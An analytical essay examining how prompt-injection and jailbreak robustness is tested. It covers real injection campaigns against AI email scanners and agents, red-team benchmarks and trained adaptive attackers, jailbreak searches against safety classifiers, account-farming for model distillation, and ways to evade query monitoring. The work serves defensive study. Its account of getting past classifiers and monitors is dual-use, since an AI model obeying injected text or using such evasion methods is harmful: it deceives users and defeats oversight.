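| Make an AI system produce garbage | 8,469 | Usually nothing |
| Get an AI visitor to reveal itself in what it writes | 2,499 | The telltale words in a form, forum post or chat |
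| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | What public AI search tools say about it |
| Lure an agent into contacting a server or another revealing action | 598 | The request or action |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | An invitation or a rejection |
| Extract secrets or an agent's instructions | 13 | The information, if the agent sends it back |

About a fifth of the injections have a return channel built in, but most of these come from site owners trying to detect bots. Very few injections in this collection try to steal information, which is where a return channel would be most dangerous.

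Many authors seem to publish an injection and leave it in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. The check only looked for the presence of an injection, so some authors may have improved the wording since.

Researchers at Google reported similar findings in April 2026. Most of the injections were pranks or attempts to influence search results or keep AI systems away, and there was little sign of the advanced methods in published research. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, and its owner could have seen from the server's records which visitors went there. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated.

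Payments give an attacker a clearer signal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The owner of the receiving wallet would see the money arrive but would learn nothing from the agents that refused.

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in real email attacks tried to make AI security tools classify a message as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden text addressed to the scanner. The sender doesn't see the scanner's verdict. If the email leads to a fake login page, visits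 to the page show that some copies got through, but a lack of visits could mean either that the scanner blocked the email or that people ignored it.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an October 2026 campaign against agents that can act on email. The senders impersonated company executives and a supplier, with invoices for around $88,000. An invisible instruction told any agent reading the message to forward it to an address at the target's company, apparently to get it into the queue for payment. The forwarded copy would never leave the company, so the sender would get no sign that the agent had obeyed. They might eventually receive a payment, but the visible message was also meant to persuade a human, so the payment wouldn't show whether the agent or the human had been deceived. In Sublime's tests, some models never mentioned the hidden text, some included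 it in a summary, and others recognised the attack.

Counts of attacks like these may be too high or too low. Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible characters that can hide instructions to an AI system, and instead found financial phishing that used the same characters to get past ordinary filters. The search also flagged the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain those characters. Searches for known phrases miss injections in unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues' crawl largely missed pages behind a login and couldn't detect sites that show an injection only to selected agents. An author who had practised on a private copy until the text read like ordinary business content would be among the least likely to be counted.

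## What budgets do developers and governments test with?

Developers see few real attackers before releasing a model, so they test it with simulated ones and must decide how well prepared and persistent to make them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports prompt-injection tests with five sets of attacks on the same model. One attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and had practised on those scenarios beforehand. At the other extreme, a fixed benchmark replayed texts that people had written against other models.

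On the benchmark, the chance of breaking a scenario was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The table gives the results of the other four tests, with and without safeguards against prompt injection. The safeguards in the first three rows are probes, which check what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The safeguard in the last row is auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

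| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

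### The fixed benchmark

Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers. It has 1,804 attack texts for 37 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and computer use (where the agent works through a graphical interface). The texts never change, so an attacker with 15 attempts picks 15 of them and sends them without learning anything between attempts.

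The three percentages for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, each scenario had about 193. If the five successes also fell in five different scenarios, 15 randomly chosen runs per scenario would include a success in

15/193 × 5/37 ≈ 1.05%

of cases, and ten runs in 0.70%, which agrees with the published figures. Even an attacker who used every run would have broken at most five scenarios, or 14%.

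Other models did worse. At 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their prompt-injection probes. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so this difference probably doesn't explain Claude's lead.

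### The competition behind the benchmark

The attack texts come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. Each scenario was a conversation already under way between a user and an agent. Entrants wrote text to fill a gap in something the agent had just read, such as the body of a marketing email.

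Entrants knew far more than the sender of a malicious email usually does. They knew exactly which action they had to cause, and they could see the whole conversation and which tools the agent had used so far. After each try they saw the agent's response and could revise their text before asking for a verdict. They didn't know which of the 13 models they were attacking, because the organisers gave the models random names that differed between entrants.

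In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid the action from the user. An agent that took the action but told the user counted as having resisted.

Entrants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%; dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. Their choice seems right, since an attempt that the entrant could see had failed is still a failed attempt. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

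The most resistant model, Opus 4.5, looks less secure when measured by the share of scenarios broken. Entrants broke 13 of 37 scenarios on it after about 12,000 tries, or roughly 320 per scenario. They broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate on every model, but this count includes repeated successes in scenarios that were already broken, so it doesn't mean that entrants would eventually have broken the remaining 24 on Opus 4.5.

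Dziemian and colleagues call their results "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability" because entrants knew so much. A cautious reader might find that claim too strong on two counts, and the published data support the objection.

First, the rates average over attackers of all skill levels, from beginners to experts. One person, for example, wrote all 63 texts in a family that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Second, a harmful action counts only if the model's answer also conceals it. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer passed the concealment check only 23.7% of the time, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of tries.

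The format also restricted entrants to attacks that caused the harm in a single turn by the agent. An earlier challenge on the same platform, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), included attacks over several turns. In one, an entrant posing as a user got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

### What choosing transferable attacks does to the score

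For the first version of the benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% in the competition, and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5%. Success rates rise when a tester keeps only attacks that have worked at least once.

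The results also depend on which model the attacks had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the 2,679 texts came from successful attacks on Opus 4.5, so a resistant model mostly faced attacks that people had found on weaker models.

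For the version used on Fable 5.1, Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on many models. This makes the benchmark harder for a typical new model, because these attacks exploit weaknesses that models share. But it also leaves out attacks that work on only one model, and one of those would be enough for someone targeting a particular product. A score of 1.0% is therefore better evidence about attacks already in circulation than about an attacker who sets out to break Fable 5.1.

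The competition can also bias comparisons between models. Entrants tailor their texts to the competing models, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark than models that took no part. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't in the competitions. The opposite bias is harder to remove. The organisers give each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones to help it improve their robustness, so the developer's later models may have learned to resist similar texts. Only the UK institute and CAISI receive the full data.

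Regular updates help with both problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The edition of the benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks than the previous edition.

### How Gray Swan trained the adaptive attackers

For coding and computer use, Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers.

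Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports 200 live attempts per scenario but does not report how many practice queries either attacker made. It says that the attackers refine their texts "based on model interactions", but does not specify whether they see only the agent's actions or also its reasoning and the output of the safeguards.

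The extra training made far more difference than any plausible change in the number of attempts. With the same 200 attempts per scenario, the share that succeeded rose from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1, and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 with thinking switched on. Opus 5 resisted the first attacker better than Fable 5.1 did but the second attacker worse, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could have judged either model safer, depending on the test.

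The probes reduce successful attempts much more than they reduce the number of scenarios the attacker breaks. Against the stronger attacker, they cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. On Opus 5, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. The probes therefore greatly reduce the risk from an attacker who gets one try, but hardly reduce it from one who gets 200.

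A model's own settings can affect an attacker's success rate as much as a safeguard does. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking and in 40.30% without it. In Gray Swan's tests for earlier system cards, some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default had changed and the test software hadn't set the option explicitly.

Shade did much worse in computer use. It succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and the total was the same with and without the probes. It succeeded five times against Opus 5, but Anthropic doesn't regard the difference between the models as meaningful because there were so few successes.

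### The role of the fallback model

Most of the successful coding attacks on "Fable 5.1" were attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request. The coding scenarios triggered that classifier on 95% of requests with the first attacker and about 64% with the stronger one.

With the stronger attacker, every success came through Opus 4.8. If 56.87% of all attempts succeeded and Opus 4.8 handled 64% of all attempts, then about 89% of the attempts it handled succeeded. Fable 5.1 withstood every request it answered itself, which is good evidence that the newer model is more resistant, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. The classifier determined which model received each request, so Fable 5.1 may have received requests that were easier to withstand. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, which are likely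 to resemble Opus 4.8 more than they resemble Fable 5.1.

The pattern in the browser test is the same but less extreme. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts, and 20 of the 29 successes were against it. Attempts succeeded about 17% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 handled them itself.

The fixed benchmark did not reveal this weakness. Fallback models served 1,653 of its runs and failed in one (0.06%), while Fable 5.1 failed in 0.07% of its own. Anthropic correctly concludes that fallbacks don't degrade robustness on this benchmark. But half of the benchmark's coding runs went to Opus 4.8, the same model that the stronger attacker beat nine times out of ten.

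It makes sense to include the fallback in the test, because users get it too. So a classifier meant to prevent misuse of the model for hacking left users more exposed to another kind of harm. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Are the adaptive tests too generous?

Anthropic calls the threat model behind the Shade tests "deliberately permissive" because, it says, real attackers don't know the deployment they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

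The first reason holds better for some parts of a deployment than for others. The product itself is hard to keep secret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, posted the model's full system prompt and tool definitions online the same day. The file had 953,659 characters and described 128 tools, while the version Anthropic published had 31,881 characters.

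The victim's situation, such as the user's request and the accounts the agent can reach, is much harder to discover. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would need separate research to learn details such as a particular email's identifier. Shade was trained on the exact tasks it was tested on, so the test is generous to the attacker in this respect. Gray Swan could measure this advantage by training Shade on some scenarios and testing it on others.

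The second reason applies to only some of the figures. Every scenario got the same number of attempts, so the 56.87% is also the average chance that an attempt picked at random from the 200 succeeds. An attacker at that level wouldn't need many attempts, so the risk of being caught on the hundredth would hardly matter. With the probes on, about one attempt in eight succeeded. The risk of detection matters more for the scenario counts, particularly for the first attacker, whose 31 broken scenarios depended on many attempts.

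Victims also may not notice repeated attempts. When an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes, each victim sees a single attempt. Victims also can't see an attacker practicing on the attacker's own account, though the provider could notice it.

So the strongest argument that the tests are generous to the attacker is that it can practice on the right scenarios. The number of attempts matters less. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a "highly permissive" case and a useful stress test, and will make it the main coding benchmark. This is reasonable for comparing models, because the first attacker had become too weak to reveal some of their vulnerabilities. The 56.87% should not be read as a forecast of how often Claude Code users will be attacked successfully.

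The browser test gives the attacker less room to adapt, since its attacks came from work on Claude Opus 4.7 and weren't revised for Fable 5.1 or auto mode. But it gives the attacks more exposure. The testers chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, whereas in real use an agent may never read the planted text. The test also leaves out an ordinary configuration, in which the customer hasn't switched auto mode on. Neither column of results describes that case, because Claude Cowork, the product in which the test ran, uses the probes even when auto mode is off.

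### What other testers have chosen

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested the effects of repeating attacks and adapting them separately. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases. The institute and testers from its UK counterpart developed new attacks, which succeeded in 81% of cases on user tasks they hadn't been developed on. Repeating attacks 25 times without revising them raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

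The test with new user tasks avoids the main objection to Shade, because the attackers couldn't prepare for the exact request. The increase over the standard attack was still sevenfold.

Google's May 2025 account of defending Gemini describes automated attackers that keep running against successive versions of the model. Some received a probability of success after each query, which is more feedback than a customer would normally see. The attackers used these queries to produce a text that would work across many conversations, and Google then measured how often it worked. Defences that stopped fixed attacks often did much worse once the attacker could adapt to them, as Nasr and colleagues also found.

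OpenAI's GPT-Red also gets a lot of feedback but a limited number of tries. The UK AI Security Institute measures its jailbreak tests in expert time instead of queries.

| Test | Attempts | Feedback during the test | Safeguards | Unit of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark on Fable 5.1 | 1, 10 or 15 | None | Blocking classifiers and fallback, no probes | Chance of at least one success |
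| Shade on Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | Interactions with the model, details unstated | Classifiers and fallback, with and without probes | Attempts, and scenarios with at least one success |
| Anthropic's browser test | 10 per scenario | None used to revise attacks | Classifiers and fallback, with and without auto mode | Attempts, and scenarios with at least one success |
| Gray Swan competition | 271,588 in total | The agent's response | Models without a finished product around them | Tries that passed the checks |
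| CAISI, repetition test | 25 | None used to revise attacks | None added | Tasks with at least one success |
| UK institute, jailbreaks | As many as the time allows | Replies, sometimes the reasoning of monitoring models | On, with some enforcement switched off | Time to a universal jailbreak |

These differences make it unsafe to compare one developer's percentage with another's, even when both call the result an attack success rate. Shared tests partly solve this problem. Reflection, for example, also uses both the Gray Swan benchmark and Shade. But if many developers rely on the same company's attackers, they may all miss the same weaknesses.

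Gray Swan has begun to test finished products too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents in the software that customers use. Entrants in such a programme face the product's real filters and tools, but they have permission to attack, so the bounty can't show how many attempts a criminal would get before somebody intervened.

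## Can a provider enforce a limit on queries?

A tester who allows an attacker 200 queries assumes something would stop the 201st. On a hosted service, this could be a rate limit, the price, a ban, an identity check, or software that detects a series of related queries.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported attacks that didn't face most of these obstacles. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* found that pass-or-block answers were enough to develop jailbreaks for two systems. The attack took about 660,000 queries (roughly $330) against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 (roughly $210) against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. According to a note on the OpenAI result, AISI used accounts that were not subject to bans. On a standard account, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban.

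This exemption matters because the search set off many flags, as *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries raised a flag and the provider closed an account after ten flags. The search would then use up 33,000 accounts, or 330 if the provider waited for 1,000 flags. The result therefore shows that an attacker can break these classifiers with very little feedback per query, but not that an ordinary customer could send enough queries to do it. Skill is another obstacle, since the method took months to develop and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

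### Rate limits and prices

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. At 1,000 queries a day, a search that takes 660,000 queries would take one account nearly two years, but 660 accounts could finish it in a day. A rate limit therefore stops an attacker with one account, but it caps an attacker's total queries only if something else limits the number of accounts. A service that businesses use heavily also can't set its limit very low. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, enough to send 660,000 queries in about six hours.

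Opening more accounts doesn't reduce the total cost of an attack, unless the attacker pays with stolen cards or uses someone else's API key (the password a program uses to access the service). But the institute's queries cost only 50 cents per thousand on Anthropic's system and 26 cents per thousand on OpenAI's. To raise the cost of the cheaper search to $21,000, a provider would have to charge everyone 100 times as much.

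### Bans, and how many accounts attackers have

Bans stop people who can't easily get another account. The best public evidence on how many accounts a determined group can get comes from accusations that companies copied models by distillation, which takes huge numbers of queries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers like these usually buy access from resellers, who replace each account that Anthropic bans. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

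Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns. The last column of the table shows the average number of exchanges per account per day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 470 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
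| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages are rough because the set of active accounts kept changing. For example, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

These are allegations by a competitor. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies accused by then had responded. But other organisations have made similar accusations. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation, accusing six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

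At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, the institute's 660,000 queries would take a little over five hours. A threat model with hundreds of thousands of queries is therefore realistic for a large organisation, at least if the queries look harmless. Requests meant to copy a model mostly look harmless because they ask for ordinary coding and reasoning, but a search for a jailbreak keeps triggering filters. If a provider closed each account after ten flags, 24,000 accounts would allow 240,000 flagged queries. A state or a large company might manage that, but an individual criminal probably couldn't.

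A ban may also stop an attacker only until they find another way to get access. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that offered Claude to life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

### Identity checks and restricted access

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This should stop a reseller from registering thousands of accounts under invented identities. It doesn't stop someone who has stolen an API key from a legitimate company, or a real company that hides whom it works for. Anthropic says MiniMax collected exchanges with American models through a reseller it had set up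 as a shell company.

Checks also make more work for honest applicants. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often, but many of their honest users have little money or paperwork.

A provider can go further and offer a model only to approved customers. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. In April, however, Security Management reported that Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

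Strong protection for one model may also lead attackers to switch to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after the model's safeguards interfered, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. The defender still gains if the alternatives are less capable.

### Comparing queries on image classifiers

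Unlike these measures, stateful detection searches for suspicious patterns across many queries. It suits image classifiers because most attacks on them send long series of nearly identical images.

In the system described by Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, a neural network E converts each image to 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. For every new query x, the provider finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, x₁ to x₅₀, and computes the average distance:

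d(x) = (1/50) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.

If d(x) is below a set threshold, the provider treats the query as part of an attack and can close the account.

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average to produce one targeted adversarial example, and the system detected it 288 times. The label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is as early as possible for a system that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker would therefore need 288 accounts for one image with the first attack and 6,377 with the second. Among attacks that disguised each query, the best succeeded 76% of the time and still set off 97 detections on average.

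Avoiding detection with a single account would be slow or expensive. If the provider kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker who waited for the record to clear before each of the 97 detections would need 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the provider kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones with unrelated images, but the attack would then cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the best attack without the defence. These estimates assume that the attacker knows when a detection is coming, so a real attack would probably take longer or cost more.

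Chen and colleagues assume that each account costs the attacker something. *Blacklight* assumes that accounts are practically free, so it compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects any that match too closely. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. Rejecting the detected queries cut persistent attackers' success rate to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under Chen and colleagues' system.

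In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) later tested adaptive attacks on four stateful defences, including both of these. The attacks' success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with the defences active throughout. The attacks used rejections as feedback, since each one reveals something about which queries a defence treats as similar. Earlier tests had included attackers who disguised their queries, but not attackers who learned from rejections.

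Stateful detection also does nothing against transfer attacks or attacks practiced on a downloaded copy of the model, because the provider never sees the practice queries.

A stricter threshold catches more disguised attacks but flags more innocent customers. Chen and colleagues set theirs to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. A customer who submits 10,000 unrelated photographs would get about ten flags, so a provider that closed accounts at the first flag would soon lose most of its heavy users. The problem is worse for customers whose images naturally resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera.

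### Comparing queries to language models

Similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack in text. An attacker can ask for parts of a harmful task in very different words, while honest companies send the same template thousands of times. A stateful defence for a language model therefore has to assess what a user's requests could accomplish together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes one that reviews a user's past queries and the model's answers, and blocks the user once they collectively indicate misuse. This relies on each user keeping the same account, and attackers may change accounts.

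*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who split a task between identities that the provider can't connect. In its simulations, an attacker who learned only from whether each request passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. The paper concludes that a provider can't keep wrongful refusals low and also protect strongly against repeated tries without a further safeguard, such as a reliable way to link accounts.

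Detecting copying campaigns raises a similar problem, since each account may look normal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of recent traffic with past traffic from honest users and reports good results on 14 combinations of attack and normal queries. But in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), the same kind of test raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases on real chatbot conversations, when its threshold was meant to allow 1%.

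Khilar added simulated copying campaigns, each spread over 50 accounts, to these conversations. The detectors looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction more than those of ordinary user groups had in earlier weeks. The table shows how the most robust detector performed on 17 weeks of traffic not used to design it.

| Traffic | Weeks in which the detector caught it |
|---|---|
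| Copying with questions from a maths dataset | 100% |
| The same, with half the questions replaced by ordinary users' prompts | 57% |
| Copying with real users' prompts, chosen to include more maths | 4% |
| An honest benchmark test run from ten accounts | 100% |
| An honest benchmark test run from three accounts | 34% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.9% |

The detector caught an honest customer running a benchmark from ten accounts as reliably as it caught the plainest form of copying. This isn't only a weakness of one detector. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some group of honest users behaves exactly like the campaign. Any test that would flag the campaign would flag that group too, so if α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms,

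share of campaign weeks detected ≤ α/π.

If such a group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks.

Moonshot's alleged method is a hard case for this reason. Anthropic says the company forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, so the requests were real and each account sent only about six a day. Khilar thinks it may be impossible to detect such traffic by looking only at queries, but didn't simulate it.

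The favourable results also come from small groups of accounts. The 50 copying accounts made up at least 14% of each monitored group, but they would make up 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When copying accounts made up 2.5% or less of the group, none of Khilar's detectors had both a good detection rate and an acceptable false alarm rate. A campaign could also distort the detector's record of normal traffic by growing slowly, which cut detection of the plain maths campaign from 98% to 32%.

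Campaigns that escaped every detector gave the copied model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. That estimate comes from one very small model and one maths test, so it may not hold for the large developers Anthropic describes.

Providers can link accounts using information other than the text of their queries. Anthropic used network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Khilar found that if a provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts this way, comparing queries could reveal nearly all the rest, under favourable assumptions about the threshold and the campaign's size. A jailbreak search should be easier to notice than copying, because it triggers a series of flags that few honest customers would trigger. AISI recommends monitoring traffic in batches for this reason.

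### The costs to honest users

Even an accurate rule can ban more honest customers than attackers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and a rule bans 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would ban 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers. Human review before a ban would reduce mistakes, but the attacker could keep sending queries during the review.

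Several people often share one account. A company may run a chatbot for thousands of customers through a single account, so one persistent jailbreaker could get the whole service suspended. Resellers deliberately create the same problem. Anthropic describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A provider that counts flags on such an account can't tell whether one person triggered them all. If it bans the account, the person responsible may move to another of the reseller's accounts.

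Monitoring can also expose people who never chose to deal with the provider, such as a reseller's customers. According to Anthropic's report, the requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded included internal code and working passwords from several companies. The engineer who entered them had no way of knowing that they would reach Anthropic.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their data. This protects confidential work but removes the history that stateful detection needs. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide the content of its requests, and its customers continued to reach Claude through similar services after the bans. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention and checks on users and their institutions.

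A provider can avoid storing full queries. The system by Chen and colleagues stores 256 numbers per image instead of the image, and *Blacklight* stores fingerprints designed to be impossible to reverse. Whether a customer who has forbidden retention would accept either depends on the contract. A provider could also delete all content and keep only a count of flags for each account, which would be enough to support bans but not to compare queries.

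## Can a limit on queries give a guarantee?

A cap on queries can be part of a proof in cryptography, because cryptographers write the attacker's access and number of queries into the definition of security. Such a proof covers every attacker with the given resources, whereas a test measures how often particular attackers succeed.

### Security as a game

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000, the full version of a 1997 paper) defines security for encryption with a shared secret key as a game.

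1. A referee picks a random key and secretly decides on "left" or "right".
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, and the referee encrypts the left or the right one, according to that decision. The attacker can repeat this many times and choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker guesses whether the referee chose left or right.

This is a chosen-plaintext attack, because the attacker chooses the messages. The attacker's advantage is

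P(attacker answers "right" when it is right) − P(attacker answers "right" when it is left),

which is 0 for somebody who tosses a coin and 1 for somebody who always knows. Concrete security puts a number on the largest advantage that any attacker could have with running time t, q queries and a given amount of encrypted text. Bellare and colleagues count queries separately from computation because it is usually harder to obtain genuine encrypted messages than to run a program on one's own machine.

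One of their results concerns cipher block chaining (CBC), a popular way to encrypt long messages in blocks of l bits. After n blocks, the attacker's advantage is at most

2ε + (n² − n)/2^l,

where ε is the advantage that an attacker with similar resources could have against the underlying cipher. With 64-bit blocks, a million blocks (8 megabytes) make the second term about one in 18 million. At four billion blocks (34 gigabytes) it is close to 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The researchers also describe attacks that match the bound up to a constant, so the danger is real. Users can keep the guarantee by changing the key in time.

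The guarantee still depends on ε. Nobody has proved that ε is small for a real cipher. Cryptographers assume it is small because long public efforts to break the best ciphers have failed.

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also request decryptions of ciphertexts they choose. They propose two messages, receive the encryption of one as a challenge, and must identify which message was encrypted. The weaker definition, CCA1, allows decryption requests only before the attacker sees the challenge, while CCA2 also allows them afterwards for any ciphertext except the challenge itself.

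The timing of queries can matter more than their number. Suppose a scheme adds a meaningless last bit to each encrypted text and ignores it when decrypting. After seeing the challenge, an attacker can flip that bit, ask for the decryption and read the message, so one query is enough. No number of earlier queries helps in this way. In other cases, a query before the challenge may reveal which two messages are worth proposing, and the attacker can't change them afterwards. Phan and Pointcheval (2004) proved that, in general, no number of queries after the challenge can replace one before it, or the other way round.

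An attacker who practises on an agent before knowing the victim's task resembles a CCA1 attacker. One who can revise a text after seeing how the victim's agent responds is closer to a CCA2 attacker. A single query budget for both attackers would hide this difference.

### Guessing tags and passwords

A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key who guesses a 32-bit tag at random has a 1 in 2^32 chance of being right, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. With q different guesses for the same message, the chance that one is right is q/2^32. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

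| Guesses | 32-bit tag | 64-bit tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 18 quintillion |
| 4,096 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4.5 quadrillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 18 trillion |
| 4.3 billion | Certain | 1 in 4.3 billion |

At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would try every 32-bit tag in 50 days. A system that changes the key after 4,096 failures limits the chance of a correct guess to one in a million.

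NIST's *Block Cipher Modes*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, turns this into a formula for the length of the tag:

length in bits ≥ log₂(failures allowed / acceptable risk).

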